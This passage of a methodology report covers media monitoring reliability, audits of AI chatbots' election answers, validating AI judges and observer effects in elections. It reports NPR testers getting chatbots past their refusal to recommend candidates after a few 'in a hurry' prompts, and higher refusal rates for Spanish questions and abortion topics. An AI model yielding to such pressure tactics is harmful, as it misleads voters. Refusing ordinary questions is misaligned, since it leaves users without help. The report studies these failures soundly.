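The statistician Kilem Gwet designed an alternative, AC1, that is less sensitive to rare categories. It gives 0.88 for the two coders in the example, and 0.89 if the person who watched nothing replaces one of them. Kappa seems the better guide when the rare category matters most, as it often does for monitors looking for hostile coverage. The clearest solution is to publish the full table of agreements and disagreements, so that readers can calculate whichever coefficient they trust.

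A small test is also imprecise. With 100 items and so few negative ones, the 95 per cent range around 0.44 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.75. For rare categories, Krippendorff recommends drawing a test sample with enough items of each kind.

### What published studies leave out

Academic researchers often skip reliability checks or describe them too briefly for anyone to repeat them. *Assessing the Reporting of Reliability in Published Content Analyses* (Lovejoy, Watson and colleagues, 2014) examined 581 content analyses published in three leading communication journals between 1985 and 2010 and found that 24 per cent reported no reliability check.

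Among the 441 articles that did report one, 49 per cent used a coefficient that corrects for chance, and 37 per cent tested all of their material or a probability sample, in which every item has a known chance of selection. Only 34 per cent described their sampling in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The 37 per cent is probably an underestimate, because Lovejoy and colleagues assumed that a sample was improper if the article did not describe it. The reporting of coefficients improved over the 26 years, but the sampling did not.

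A researcher who picks the test items by hand can choose clear ones and get a high reliability score. Averaging across variables can also mislead. If coders agree perfectly on nine easy variables, such as the date and the name of the newspaper, but reach only 0.44 on a tenth, tone, the average is still 0.94. Lovejoy and colleagues therefore ask for a separate coefficient for every variable. They tested their own coding on 86 randomly chosen articles and report alphas from 0.84 to 0.93.

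### One day of news in 94 countries

Media monitors also work outside elections. Since 1995, the Global Media Monitoring Project has measured how often women appear in the news on one day every five years. WACC, an international organisation that campaigns for communication rights, coordinates the project. Volunteers in each country, including women's groups, students, academics and journalists' unions, use the same tool to code newspapers, broadcasts and news websites.

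The most recent monitoring day was 6 May 2025. According to WACC's *Who Makes the News?* (2025), the final data cover 30,049 articles from 94 countries and 58,563 people who appeared in them. WACC's *GMMP 2025 Highlights of Findings* (2025) reports that women were 26 per cent of the people seen, heard or spoken about in print and broadcast news, up from 17 per cent in 1995. Only two of those nine percentage points came after 2010. Women's share was closest to equal in North American media, at about four in ten, and was 19 per cent in both Asia and the Middle East.

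Monitoring the news for a single day makes the project manageable for volunteers, but that day's events affect the results. The choice of a new pope, made by cardinals who are all men, was the main story in many countries on 6 May. In Pakistan, national security dominated the day's coverage. According to the newspaper Dawn, 13 volunteers there monitored 20 outlets and found that women were 11 per cent of the people in print, television and radio news. The Pakistani report says that the findings reflect wider trends, which may be true, but data from one unusual day are not enough to show it.

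The global figure is more dependable because it combines many different news agendas and has hardly moved across several monitoring days. Even so, the 58,563 people are not independent observations, just as votes from one polling station are not independent in a quick count. A change of one or two points in a single topic between 2020 and 2025, such as the one-point rise in women's share of economic news, may be due to events on the two monitoring days.

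Detailed breakdowns rest on far fewer articles. Stories about gender-based violence made up 1.8 per cent of the sample, or about 540 articles. WACC reports that 0.9 per cent of these concerned partner violence against gender-diverse people, which is about five articles in the global sample.

Some of the volunteers belong to groups that campaign for better coverage of women, so an editor might suspect them of finding what they expected. This matters little for the 26 per cent figure, because deciding whether a person in a news story is a woman takes little judgement. It is a more serious concern for the finding that only 13 per cent of stories on gender-based violence clearly challenge gender stereotypes, because coders must decide what counts as a challenge.

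### When coders agree on the wrong thing

A study needs coding that is both reliable, meaning it gives the same result whoever does it, and valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure. Even a high reliability coefficient cannot establish validity.

Double coding cannot find bias in the categories themselves. If a codebook told monitors to mark any report of a strike as negative for the government, coders could follow the rule perfectly and reach a kappa of 1. But a channel that reported strikes briefly and fairly would look hostile, and one that ignored them would look neutral. Coders from similar backgrounds may also share an unwritten bias. MEMO 98 classes news that a politician negotiated a peace agreement as positive, because most of society would welcome it. In a country where many voters consider the agreement a surrender, coders who all support it would easily agree with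 each other but misjudge how those voters saw the report.

Even an accurate count can lead to a wrong conclusion. If women candidates are rarely quoted, the media may be biased against them, or the parties may not be putting them forward. The Venice Commission uses this example to explain validity, and elsewhere recommends interviewing officials and journalists to help interpret the counts.

Content analysis also can't show whether a story was true, as ACE Project's *Media Monitoring Methodology* points out. A channel could give every party equal time in a neutral tone and still report invented events about all of them. Coders can record whether a story names its sources or includes both sides. Free Press Unlimited includes a yes-or-no question on whether a story's information is verified, but coders who see only the finished story can judge only whether it looks verified. Analysts can check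 stories against outside data, such as statistics on political violence or the number of rallies each party held.

### Answering complaints from outlets

A broadcaster that comes out badly may say that the monitors were partisan, so missions try to prevent this complaint when they hire. The Venice Commission excludes members of political parties and requires monitors to disclose conflicts of interest. These rules are useful, but they can't prove that a person coded fairly. Agreement between coders with different political sympathies would be better evidence, although the election guidelines don't require missions to pair coders this way.

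A stronger objection is that the government received more airtime because it made more news. Ministers do respond to floods and receive foreign visitors, and measuring airtime does not show why an editor chose a story. Monitors can test this by comparing channels that covered the same events. If private stations gave the government 30 per cent of their political coverage and the state broadcaster gave it 70 per cent during the same weeks, the news alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Monitors can also check whether the broadcaster sought opposition comment on the minister's visits, which Kužel expects even when an event is clearly newsworthy.

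Complaints about tone are harder to answer because tone involves judgement. NDI warns monitors that tone scores are more likely than airtime figures to raise questions about their methods. If monitors report airtime and tone separately, a dispute over tone does not affect the airtime figures. Monitors can also show how much a dispute matters. In the example of 100 items, 5 per cent of the coverage was rated negative by both coders, and 15 per cent by at least one. If a channel's coverage looks hostile even at the lower figure, the disagreements do not affect the conclusion.

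Other objections concern the choice of outlets or hours. NDI says a monitoring report should name the outlets, explain why the group chose them and describe the method. Lovejoy and colleagues also want researchers to make their coding rules available, though they offer their own only on request.

The best reply to most complaints is to publish the codebook, the instructions and examples given to coders, the scores for every item, and the results of the reliability test. Copyright may prevent a group from publishing the recordings, but the group can list the channel, date and exact time of each item. The broadcaster can then find the items in its own archive, code them under the same rules and show which scores it disputes. An outlet may still sue, as the social media company X sued the American monitoring group Media Matters in 2023.

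## How can a watchdog sample and score AI systems and company promises?

If a broadcaster disputes a monitor's score, both sides can check a recording of the programme, and they know every viewer saw the same thing. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person who asks, and usually only that person and the company see it. A watchdog that wants to know how often chatbots mislead people has to generate its own sample of answers before it can code them.

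### What breaks when the subject is a chatbot

Only OpenAI could list the questions people ask ChatGPT, so an outsider can't draw a random sample of real conversations. Any error rate a watchdog reports applies to the questions it chose to ask, and readers have to judge how closely those resemble what people really ask.

The answers also vary because a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong a minute later. States United, an American nonprofit, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions. Its report, *AI and Elections*, found that their answers were inconsistent even as their accuracy improved. Two users can also get different answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, lists the user's subscription, location, language and earlier conversations among the causes in its *Frequently Asked Questions About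 Our Methodology*.

Companies build one model into several products and add different instructions, filters and search tools to each. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard found that chatbots handled false narratives better than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot's score is therefore a poor guide to the AI summaries on the same company's search page.

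Models also change without notice. Metaxa and Engler's *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026) describes their project AI Watchman, which asks chatbots the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared to refuse more questions about abortion. A week later its refusal rate was back to normal. The data cannot show why. A researcher who tested the model only that week would have mistaken the higher rate for its usual behaviour, and nobody can later ask the old version a new question.

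### Substitutes for the missing list

Most watchdogs write a fixed set of questions and put it to every chatbot. A group can unintentionally raise the error rate by choosing harder questions, so some groups base theirs on an outside list. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes how The Washington Post asked six chatbots for a voter guide to an address in every US county. The list of counties is public and complete, so nobody could accuse the reporters of picking awkward places. 48 per cent of the time, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in. That figure counts every county equally, although Loving County in Texas has fewer than a hundred residents and Los Angeles County has about ten million, so it doesn't measure the share of voters affected.

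For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, gave six models 400 prompts each about ten states. ISD chose the states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. Chatbots are most likely to repeat outdated rules for such states, so the sample is useful for finding failures but a poor basis for estimating a national error rate.

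A watchdog can use test accounts to vary the user as well as the question. McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates before the US midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of that story, NPR posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. All five chatbots it tried refused at first to recommend anyone. After two or three prompts, often with the excuse that the voter was "in a hurry", all but Google's Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates.

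OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is fair because a test with three invented people cannot measure how often such lists reach real voters. It is weaker as a defense of the safeguard, since a few prompts were enough to get past it. Test accounts also lack the months of history that shape answers to regular users.

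Donated conversations come closer to real use. For the *WildChat* dataset (2024), researchers collected a million conversations by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share what they typed. Watchdogs can draw a random sample from such a collection and put the same questions to today's models. However, people who agree to share their conversations may differ from other users, and they probably don't ask their most private questions there.

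Companies have the full record of conversations and sometimes publish figures from it. Anthropic told NPR that, in a sample from 21 to 27 September 2026, requests for advice on who or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01 per cent of US conversations with its Claude chatbot. Outsiders could not have produced this figure, and they can't check how Anthropic recognised such requests. The sample also ended five weeks before election day, when fewer people were probably deciding how to vote than in the final weeks.

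A watchdog could combine the last two sources with its own questions. If a company published the share of conversations on each topic, testers could weight their results to match, as statisticians weight groups in a sample. This is an inference from survey practice, and it would work only if the company defined its topics clearly enough for others to use them.

### How many questions are enough?

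Suppose a watchdog asks a chatbot 200 voting questions, ten times each, and 14 per cent of the 2,000 answers are wrong. A careless analyst would treat the answers as 2,000 independent draws:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 2,000) = 0.015, or 1.5 points

Answers to the same question tend to be alike, just as votes from the same polling station do. The chatbot may get Ohio's registration deadline right ten times and Nevada's wrong ten times. Each question is therefore a cluster, and the margin depends on how much the error rate differs from one question to the next. If those 200 rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the formula from the quick count gives:

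margin = 1.96 × 30 ÷ √200 = 4.2 points

The chatbot's error rate on this kind of question could plausibly be from 10 to 18 per cent. Asking every question a hundred times instead of ten would produce 20,000 answers but reduce the margin of error only to 4.1 points. Asking 2,000 different questions once each would reduce it to 1.5 points. Repeats are still worth some effort because they distinguish a chatbot that is always wrong about Nevada from one that is occasionally wrong about every state.

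The 4-point margin assumes that the watchdog drew its questions at random from a longer list. If the watchdog made up the questions instead, the margin applies to a hypothetical pool of similar questions.

Tracking one chatbot over time takes fewer questions. If the watchdog asks the same 200 questions a month later, differences in difficulty affect both months equally, so the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from randomness in the answers. In this example, that randomness adds about 0.8 points of uncertainty to each month's figure and 1.1 points to the change. A rise from 14 to 17 per cent would therefore be a real change on those 200 questions, even though each month's estimate for voting questions in general has a 4-point margin. Fortune (2025) reported on a much larger study of this kind, in which MIT researchers examined 16 million AI answers about the 2024 US election. Chara Podimata,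 one of the researchers, wants such studies for every future election.

### News questions in 18 countries

In 2025, 22 public broadcasters working in 18 countries and 14 languages tested how ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated the work and the BBC led it (EBU, 2025).

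EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) sets out the steps. The team chose 30 core questions that audiences had really asked, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. Broadcasters translated them where necessary and put them to the free version of each assistant in late May and early June 2025. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then rated the answers on five criteria:

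- accuracy, including that of direct quotations
- whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether the assistant added a point of view that the cited source did not contain
- whether the answer gave enough context for a non-expert.

For each one, the journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". After the team removed refusals, failed attempts and unrated answers, 2,709 of a possible 2,760 remained.

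The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent, and 20 per cent had significant accuracy problems.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Problems with Gemini's sourcing account for much of the 45 per cent rate of significant issues. The rate for the other three assistants is about 34 per cent. The overall rate also depends on where journalists drew the line between "some" and "significant" issues, because 81 per cent of answers had one or the other. Comparisons between countries are less reliable if journalists drew that line differently, as a reporter in Georgia and one in Canada might well have done.

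The choice of questions also affected the results. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9 per cent of answers about the World Cup and 48 per cent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" With only 30 questions, replacing a few about fast-moving stories with questions about settled facts could have changed the overall rate by several percentage points, even if more broadcasters had asked them.

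The instruction to use a particular broadcaster's reporting let journalists check answers against work they knew well and catch misquotations that outsiders would miss. But few ordinary users type such an instruction, and it may have produced sourcing errors that those users would not see. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since the same report asks for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content. That interest matters more for the ratings of context and tone than for whether a link supports a claim, which anyone can easily check.

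A similar earlier BBC test found significant issues in 51 per cent of answers. In the new round, the BBC's own share was 37 per cent. The assistants had probably improved, but the second round also switched to the free versions, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from better models. By late 2026 all four companies had updated their products again, so the 2025 figures describe versions that people no longer use.

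### Voting questions before the US midterms

In 2026, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group, to test seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, Gemini, and Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode. By late October, the researchers had collected 151,872 answers with 1.57 million citations (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

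They chose 63 races for Congress and governor that two forecasters rated as toss-ups or nearly so, and covered every candidate in them. They used Google's top autocomplete suggestions, unchanged, as the questions, which ties the questions to what voters search for. But people may write to a chatbot in longer sentences and include details about themselves, so these questions only approximate what voters would ask one.

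In a sample from October, 13.9 per cent of answers on the practicalities of voting were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The share of outdated or wrong answers was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every product supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7 per cent. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

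For the full set of questions, the researchers used a narrower definition and found a clear factual error in 5.1 per cent of answers. Including misleading claims raises the share to 10.9 per cent. Readers who see only "14 per cent" could easily mistake it for the error rate on all election questions.

A single accuracy score does not show differences in how often a chatbot fails to answer. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the researchers also asked four of the questions in Spanish. Thirty-two per cent of the Spanish voting answers were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. A chatbot that refuses difficult questions makes fewer mistakes, but it gives Spanish speakers less help.

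For one part of the test, the researchers wrote questions based on the main attacks on Democratic candidates in ten close races. They found that answers to these questions cited partisan outlets more often. The test had no matching set about Republicans, so these questions can't show whether the chatbots treat the parties alike.

IFPG had done part of the work through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model without going through the company's website or app. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. IFPG replied that it had internally checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

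AI companies have raised this objection before. In 2024, researchers rated 51 per cent of chatbots' answers to voters' questions inaccurate. VOA, the American international broadcaster, reported that Meta criticised them for using an API rather than its public chatbot. Google also expected its consumer chatbot to give better answers than the API, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Anthropic said at the time that it would add its election safeguards to the Claude chatbot first and hoped to add them to the API later.

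Testers like the API because a program can send it thousands of questions in an hour. But AlgorithmWatch concluded from its own tests that API access alone doesn't allow fully realistic investigations. IFPG was right to compare the API with the web version, and publishing the comparison would have let readers see how large a gap counted as "comparable". A convincing comparison would put a few hundred questions to both interfaces on the same day, have coders rate the answers without knowing which interface each came from, and report both error rates. Even if the web version did better, the API figures would still matter to people who use products that other companies build on Claude.

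### Instructions for citizen observers

NDI's *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters*, published in January 2026, guides citizen observers in testing chatbots. It advises them to start by finding out which chatbots people in their country use and whether voters rely on them for election information. They can interview voters and ask the companies for usage statistics.

Observers then write standard questions and put them to every chatbot in the same order in every language. The questions cover how to vote, the parties and their policies, the credibility of the election system, and human rights. For each answer, observers record the date and time, the language, the version of the chatbot and the exact text, usually with a screenshot. They test all the chatbots as close to the same time as possible, in case a company updates one of them halfway through.

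A very small team can follow NDI's advice on testing. NDI wants observers to settle their codes before the main test and change them only after a pilot. It suggests scoring accuracy on several levels, because an answer can be true but incomplete, and using separate codes for bias, refusals, the sources cited and breaches of the company's own election policy. It advises groups to repeat the test through the campaign, for instance every three months in the nine months before the vote, and again afterwards if the result is in dispute.

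Observers could start a new conversation for each question so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. They could also ask each question several times in one sitting, because otherwise they can't tell a change in the model from ordinary variation between runs.

The guide's main example is a 2025 test in Sri Lanka by Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit based in Berlin. It asked four chatbots 18 questions in English, Tamil and Sinhala, and found that questions in Tamil or English were more likely to get biased or inaccurate answers than questions in Sinhala. The group scored answers about voting 0 for a refusal, 1 for a false or misleading answer, 2 for a partly correct one and 3 for a correct one. Averaging those scores would be a mistake, because it would rank a chatbot that refuses to give a deadline below one that gives the wrong deadline, even though the wrong deadline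 is worse for a voter. Reporting the share of answers in each category avoids this problem.

A reported failure rate can depend more on how a group defines failure than on what the chatbots do. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which the firm Forum AI found that 90 per cent of chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error. Both figures come from the same answers, but the larger one includes faults that another coder might not count. Groups that want a ready-made list of categories can start with the toolkit that the EBU and BBC published alongside their study, which covers faults ranging from errors to an over-confident tone.

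### Correcting an AI judge

If a watchdog collects 150,000 answers, it has too many for people to read, so it may use an AI judge to score them. The judge will make mistakes, but the watchdog can correct the judge's count of wrong answers if it knows the judge's sensitivity (the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong) and specificity (the share of right answers it marks as right).

Take the invented chatbot again, and suppose that the 14 per cent came from an AI judge with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. The corrected rate is:

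true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

true rate = (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 ÷ 0.85 = 0.106

So about 10.6 per cent of the answers are wrong, not 14. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge's verdicts would look like this:

| | Really wrong | Really right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: wrong** | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| **Judge: right** | 11 | 849 | 860 |
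| **Total** | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

Almost a third of the answers that the judge marked wrong were right. The judge rarely makes this mistake, but it grades so many right answers that the mistakes accumulate.

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and widens the margin of error to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Even if the watchdog knows those rates exactly, the correction widens the margin, here from 4.2 points to 4.9 (4.2 divided by 0.85).

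The watchdog won't know sensitivity and specificity exactly, and a small error in specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. If specificity were 93 per cent instead of 95, the corrected rate would be 8.4 per cent, and at 97 per cent it would be 12.6. People would have to check about 450 right answers to measure specificity to within two points.

A watchdog uses those checks to validate an AI judge. It draws a random sample of answers, and two people code each one separately without seeing the judge's verdict. They measure their agreement with kappa or alpha, then settle their differences to produce a reference version. The watchdog calculates the judge's sensitivity and specificity against that reference. If the two people often disagreed, the problem is probably in the codebook, and a better judge won't fix it.

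This test should exclude the answers used to write and adjust the judge's instructions, because including them would make the judge look better than it is.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tested how well an AI judge, GPT-4.1, matched the verdicts of doctors who had marked chatbots' medical answers against written criteria. In five of seven subject areas, GPT-4.1 matched the doctors' verdicts better than the average doctor matched those of colleagues. This is encouraging for tasks with detailed written criteria, but it does not carry over to voting rules, and the researchers were validating a judge for their own company's benchmark.

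A judge can also mark correct answers as errors more often for some chatbots than for others. Suppose two chatbots are both wrong 10.6 per cent of the time, but the judge's specificity is 95 per cent for the first and only 90 per cent for the second, perhaps because it tends to mark long answers as wrong. It will report error rates of 14 and 18.5 per cent, making the second chatbot look clearly worse. A watchdog that ranks companies therefore has to validate the judge separately for each company and each language.

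The judge can also miss outdated facts. If it and the tested chatbot were both trained on last year's registration deadline, the judge will pass the wrong answer. Metaxa and Engler report that language models check facts poorly by themselves and much better with a good reference database. For voting questions, the watchdog should give the judge the official rules instead of relying on its training data.

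### Scoring company promises

A company publishes a limited number of documents, and a patient team can read them all, so watchdogs that score company promises don't need to sample. They do need their coders to score consistently. Suppose a company promised to test its models for severe risks before release, and published a one-page summary of tests for two of its three models. One coder might give full marks, another half marks, and another none. The watchdog needs a codebook that defines what counts as a test, how much detail the company must publish, and how to score missing evidence.

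Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies got zero. Companies have more reason to keep quiet about security than about any other subject, so some of the zeros may reflect silence rather than weak protection.

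The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, avoids this difficulty by grading disclosure itself. A developer gets a point for each of 100 items it makes public, so silence properly counts as a failure. In the first edition, in 2023, two researchers separately scored every item for ten developers. They agreed on about 85 per cent of the scores, with a kappa of 0.67, which only just reaches the range in which Krippendorff would allow tentative conclusions. They were judging only whether a company had published something, which is easier than judging whether it kept a promise.

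Metaxa and Engler cite the index as evidence that transparency has declined. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, but the researchers revised the items between the two editions. Part of the fall may come from stricter items, just as a media monitor's results could shift if it changed its rules for coding tone between two elections. Scoring a few companies under both sets of items would show how much of the fall came from the revision.

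The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies on broader judgements. For its 2025 editions, the institute gathered evidence, sent companies a questionnaire, and averaged letter grades from a panel of outside experts. Expert graders can weigh evidence that a checklist would miss, such as whether a safety plan makes sense. But an average of C can mean that every grader gave a C or that some gave an A and others an F, and readers would need the individual grades to tell which. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI and chooses which subjects the experts grade. Agreement among the graders could not reveal a bias in that choice, just as agreement among a media monitor's coders could not reveal a bias in its codebook.

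Letting companies reply before publication catches mistakes, since a scorer can easily overlook a document. The transparency index's researchers sent developers their draft scores and let them contest individual points, and the report on the 2024 chatbot test included companies' comments. But a company will point out a mark it deserved and did not get, and has no reason to mention one it got by mistake, so corrections mostly raise scores, and they favor companies that reply. A scorer can limit this bias by asking for public evidence with every challenge, rechecking a random selection of the points it awarded, and publishing the scores from before and after the replies.

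## Does being watched change behaviour or only move it?

A watchdog can draw a good sample, code it consistently and still publish a misleading result if the people or AI systems it examined behaved differently because they were being examined. Political scientists have measured this observer effect in elections. Observers may reduce misconduct, but party agents may instead continue it at places without observers or switch to a form that observers do not record. All three outcomes can look like a cleaner election to someone who sees only the observed places.

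### Why researchers assign observers by lottery

Observers who choose which polling stations to visit tend to pick ones that are easy to reach or that they expect to be interesting, as the political scientist Susan Hyde describes in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*. This makes a simple comparison of observed and unobserved stations misleading. If observers seek out trouble, the stations they visit can look worse than the others even if their presence prevented some fraud. Assigning observers by lottery removes this problem, because the two groups of stations then differ only by chance and by the presence of observers. If the gap between the groups is too large to be chance, the observers caused it.

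Hyde studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which ODIHR assigned observers to polling stations in a way Hyde calls "as if" random. ODIHR staff picked each team's stations arbitrarily from the national list, without using random numbers, to spread the teams across the country. In the first round, observers visited about 750 of some 1,760 stations. President Robert Kocharian averaged 54 per cent of the vote at the stations they did not visit and 5.9 points less at those they did.

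In the second round, two weeks later, the gap was 2.0 points. That figure is probably too low, because a third of the stations without observers that day had received a visit in the first round. Kocharian's share at those stations was still about 4 points lower than at stations observers never visited, perhaps because officials expected the observers to return.

Kocharian officially missed a first-round majority by 0.52 points. If all stations were the same size, losing 5.9 points at 42 per cent of them would have lowered his national share by about 2.5 points, so the observers may well have caused the runoff.

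Observers reached 70 per cent of polling stations in the capital but only 26 per cent in the region of Shirak, so part of the gap could come from where Kocharian's voters lived. When Hyde allowed for urban stations and for those near Nagorno-Karabakh, where Kocharian was born, the gap was still 5.5 points.

A difference in votes also does not prove fraud. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* warns that the Armenian gap might be an indirect effect of the observers' presence. In her second experiment, in Indonesia in 2004, Hyde randomly assigned observers from the Carter Center, an American nonprofit, to villages. The incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, did better where observers went, although nobody had accused her government of cheating. Hyde attributes this to officials following the rules more closely. In Armenia, however, observers reported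 significant irregularities, including ballot-box stuffing, at more than a tenth of the stations they visited, so deterred fraud is the more likely explanation there.

Two experiments during Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011 gave very different results. Rubin Enikolopov and colleagues used independent observers assigned at random to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 polling stations. They estimated that United Russia, the ruling party, had a true vote share at least 11 percentage points below the official figure, according to their abstract, reprinted on the blog Election Updates. The other study, *Election observer effects*, placed 768 observers at random in 21 cities and found only small effects on turnout and on the party's vote.

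Both can be right if officials in Moscow stuffed far more ballots than officials elsewhere. But researchers would also see a small effect if officials ignored the observers or changed the results after the observers had left. Such an experiment measures the fraud that observers deter, which may be much less than the fraud that takes place.

### How to measure displacement

In an invented constituency with 100 polling stations, party agents plan to add ten false votes at each, 1,000 in all. Observers go to 25 stations chosen by lottery and stop the fraud there, but the agents move half of those 250 votes to the other 75 stations, which now have about 11.7 false votes each. A researcher who compares the two groups would conclude that an observer prevents 11.7 false votes per station, more than the ten planned for any station. The true reduction is 125 votes out of 1,000. If the agents had moved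 all 250 votes, the researcher's estimate would have been 13.3 per station, although the observers would not have reduced the total at all.

The researcher therefore needs some places that displaced fraud cannot easily reach, such as whole constituencies without observers. *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities*, by Ichino and Schündeln, reports an experiment that included such constituencies during voter registration in Ghana in 2008. The electoral commission had expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly two million. The main parties accused each other of driving supporters around to register illegally.

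The researchers worked with the Coalition of Domestic Election Observers (CODEO). They grouped constituencies with similar results in the previous election and drew one in three by lottery to receive observers, which gave 13 constituencies with observers and 26 without. Within the 13, they drew about a quarter of the electoral areas, the smaller units in which people register, and observers visited those areas unannounced. The researchers measured the outcome with official registration figures for all 868 areas, so they had the same data whether or not an observer had been there.

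Registration grew by about 26 per cent on average between 2004 and 2008. The table gives the estimated difference from the constituencies that had no observers.

| Electoral area | Difference in registration growth |
|---|---|
| Observer, no other observer within 5 km | −7.6 points |
| Observer, one other within 5 km | −5.9 points |
| No observer, none within 5 km | −4.1 points |
| No observer, one within 5 km | −1.4 points |

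Within the 13 constituencies, an observer lowered growth by 3.5 points, but each observed area within 5 km raised it by 2.7 points. We would expect this if party agents drove people from an observed registration centre to the next one. Growth was 4.1 points lower even in areas far from any observer, perhaps because agents thought someone was watching the whole constituency. When the calculation ignored neighbouring areas, the estimated effect of an observer shrank to 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. Ignoring displacement exaggerated the effect in the invented example but hid it in Ghana, because observed areas there also received people displaced from other observed areas.

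Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the observers prevented about 4,600 registrations overall in the 13 constituencies, so they reduced the total as well as moving some registrations elsewhere. This estimate relies on the 4.1-point effect, which is the least certain result because a gap that large would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The 4,600 could also include eligible people whom stricter officials turned away. A later survey makes this less likely, since officials asked for identification about as often where there had been an observer (60 per cent) as where there had not (56 per cent).

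### When fraud changes into intimidation

In Ghana's 2012 election, researchers varied how many observers each constituency had. Hanson, in *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, describes how they drew constituencies by lottery to have observers at 30, 50 or 80 per cent of their stations, and then drew the stations. If agents move fraud, the unobserved stations should get worse as the share of observed ones rises. The appendix to the study, by Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016), in *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, covers 2,310 stations in 60 constituencies. To calculate the total effect of each level of observation, the researchers subtracted the average at unobserved stations in the 30 per cent group from the average at all stations in a more heavily observed group:

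total effect = average at all stations − average at unobserved stations in the 30 per cent group

Unusually high turnout is one sign of ballot stuffing. With observers at half the stations, turnout across the constituency was 5.6 points lower than the baseline. With observers at 80 per cent of stations, it was 2.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

The results for intimidation of voters depended on how close the race was. These are the figures for unobserved stations in competitive constituencies:

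| Share of stations with observers | Turnout | Intimidation during voting |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92% | 4% |
| 50% | 86% | 30% |
| 80% | 85% | 10% |

Turnout fell even at stations without observers, but intimidation there rose. Across observed and unobserved stations in competitive constituencies, intimidation was 10.9 points above the baseline when observers covered half the stations and 5.2 points above it when they covered 80 per cent. The appendix text describes this as no impact, but both increases are statistically significant in the accompanying table. A monitor who tracked only turnout would have reported a success. The figures are uncertain because the baseline comes from just five competitive constituencies, and displacement alone doesn't explain why intimidation at unobserved stations fell again at the highest level of coverage.

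Hanson reports that agents in party strongholds moved a great deal of fraud to unobserved stations, where they had better local contacts and more resources. He refers to ballot stuffing and to stations with more votes than voters. The turnout figures show no such shift. Unobserved stations in strongholds had turnout of 87, 85 and 86 per cent at the three levels. So whether observers in strongholds prevented fraud or moved it depends on the measure.

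Every constituency in this design had some observers, so fraud may have moved to the unobserved stations that serve as the baseline, which would make observers look more effective than they were. The 2008 experiment avoided this problem.

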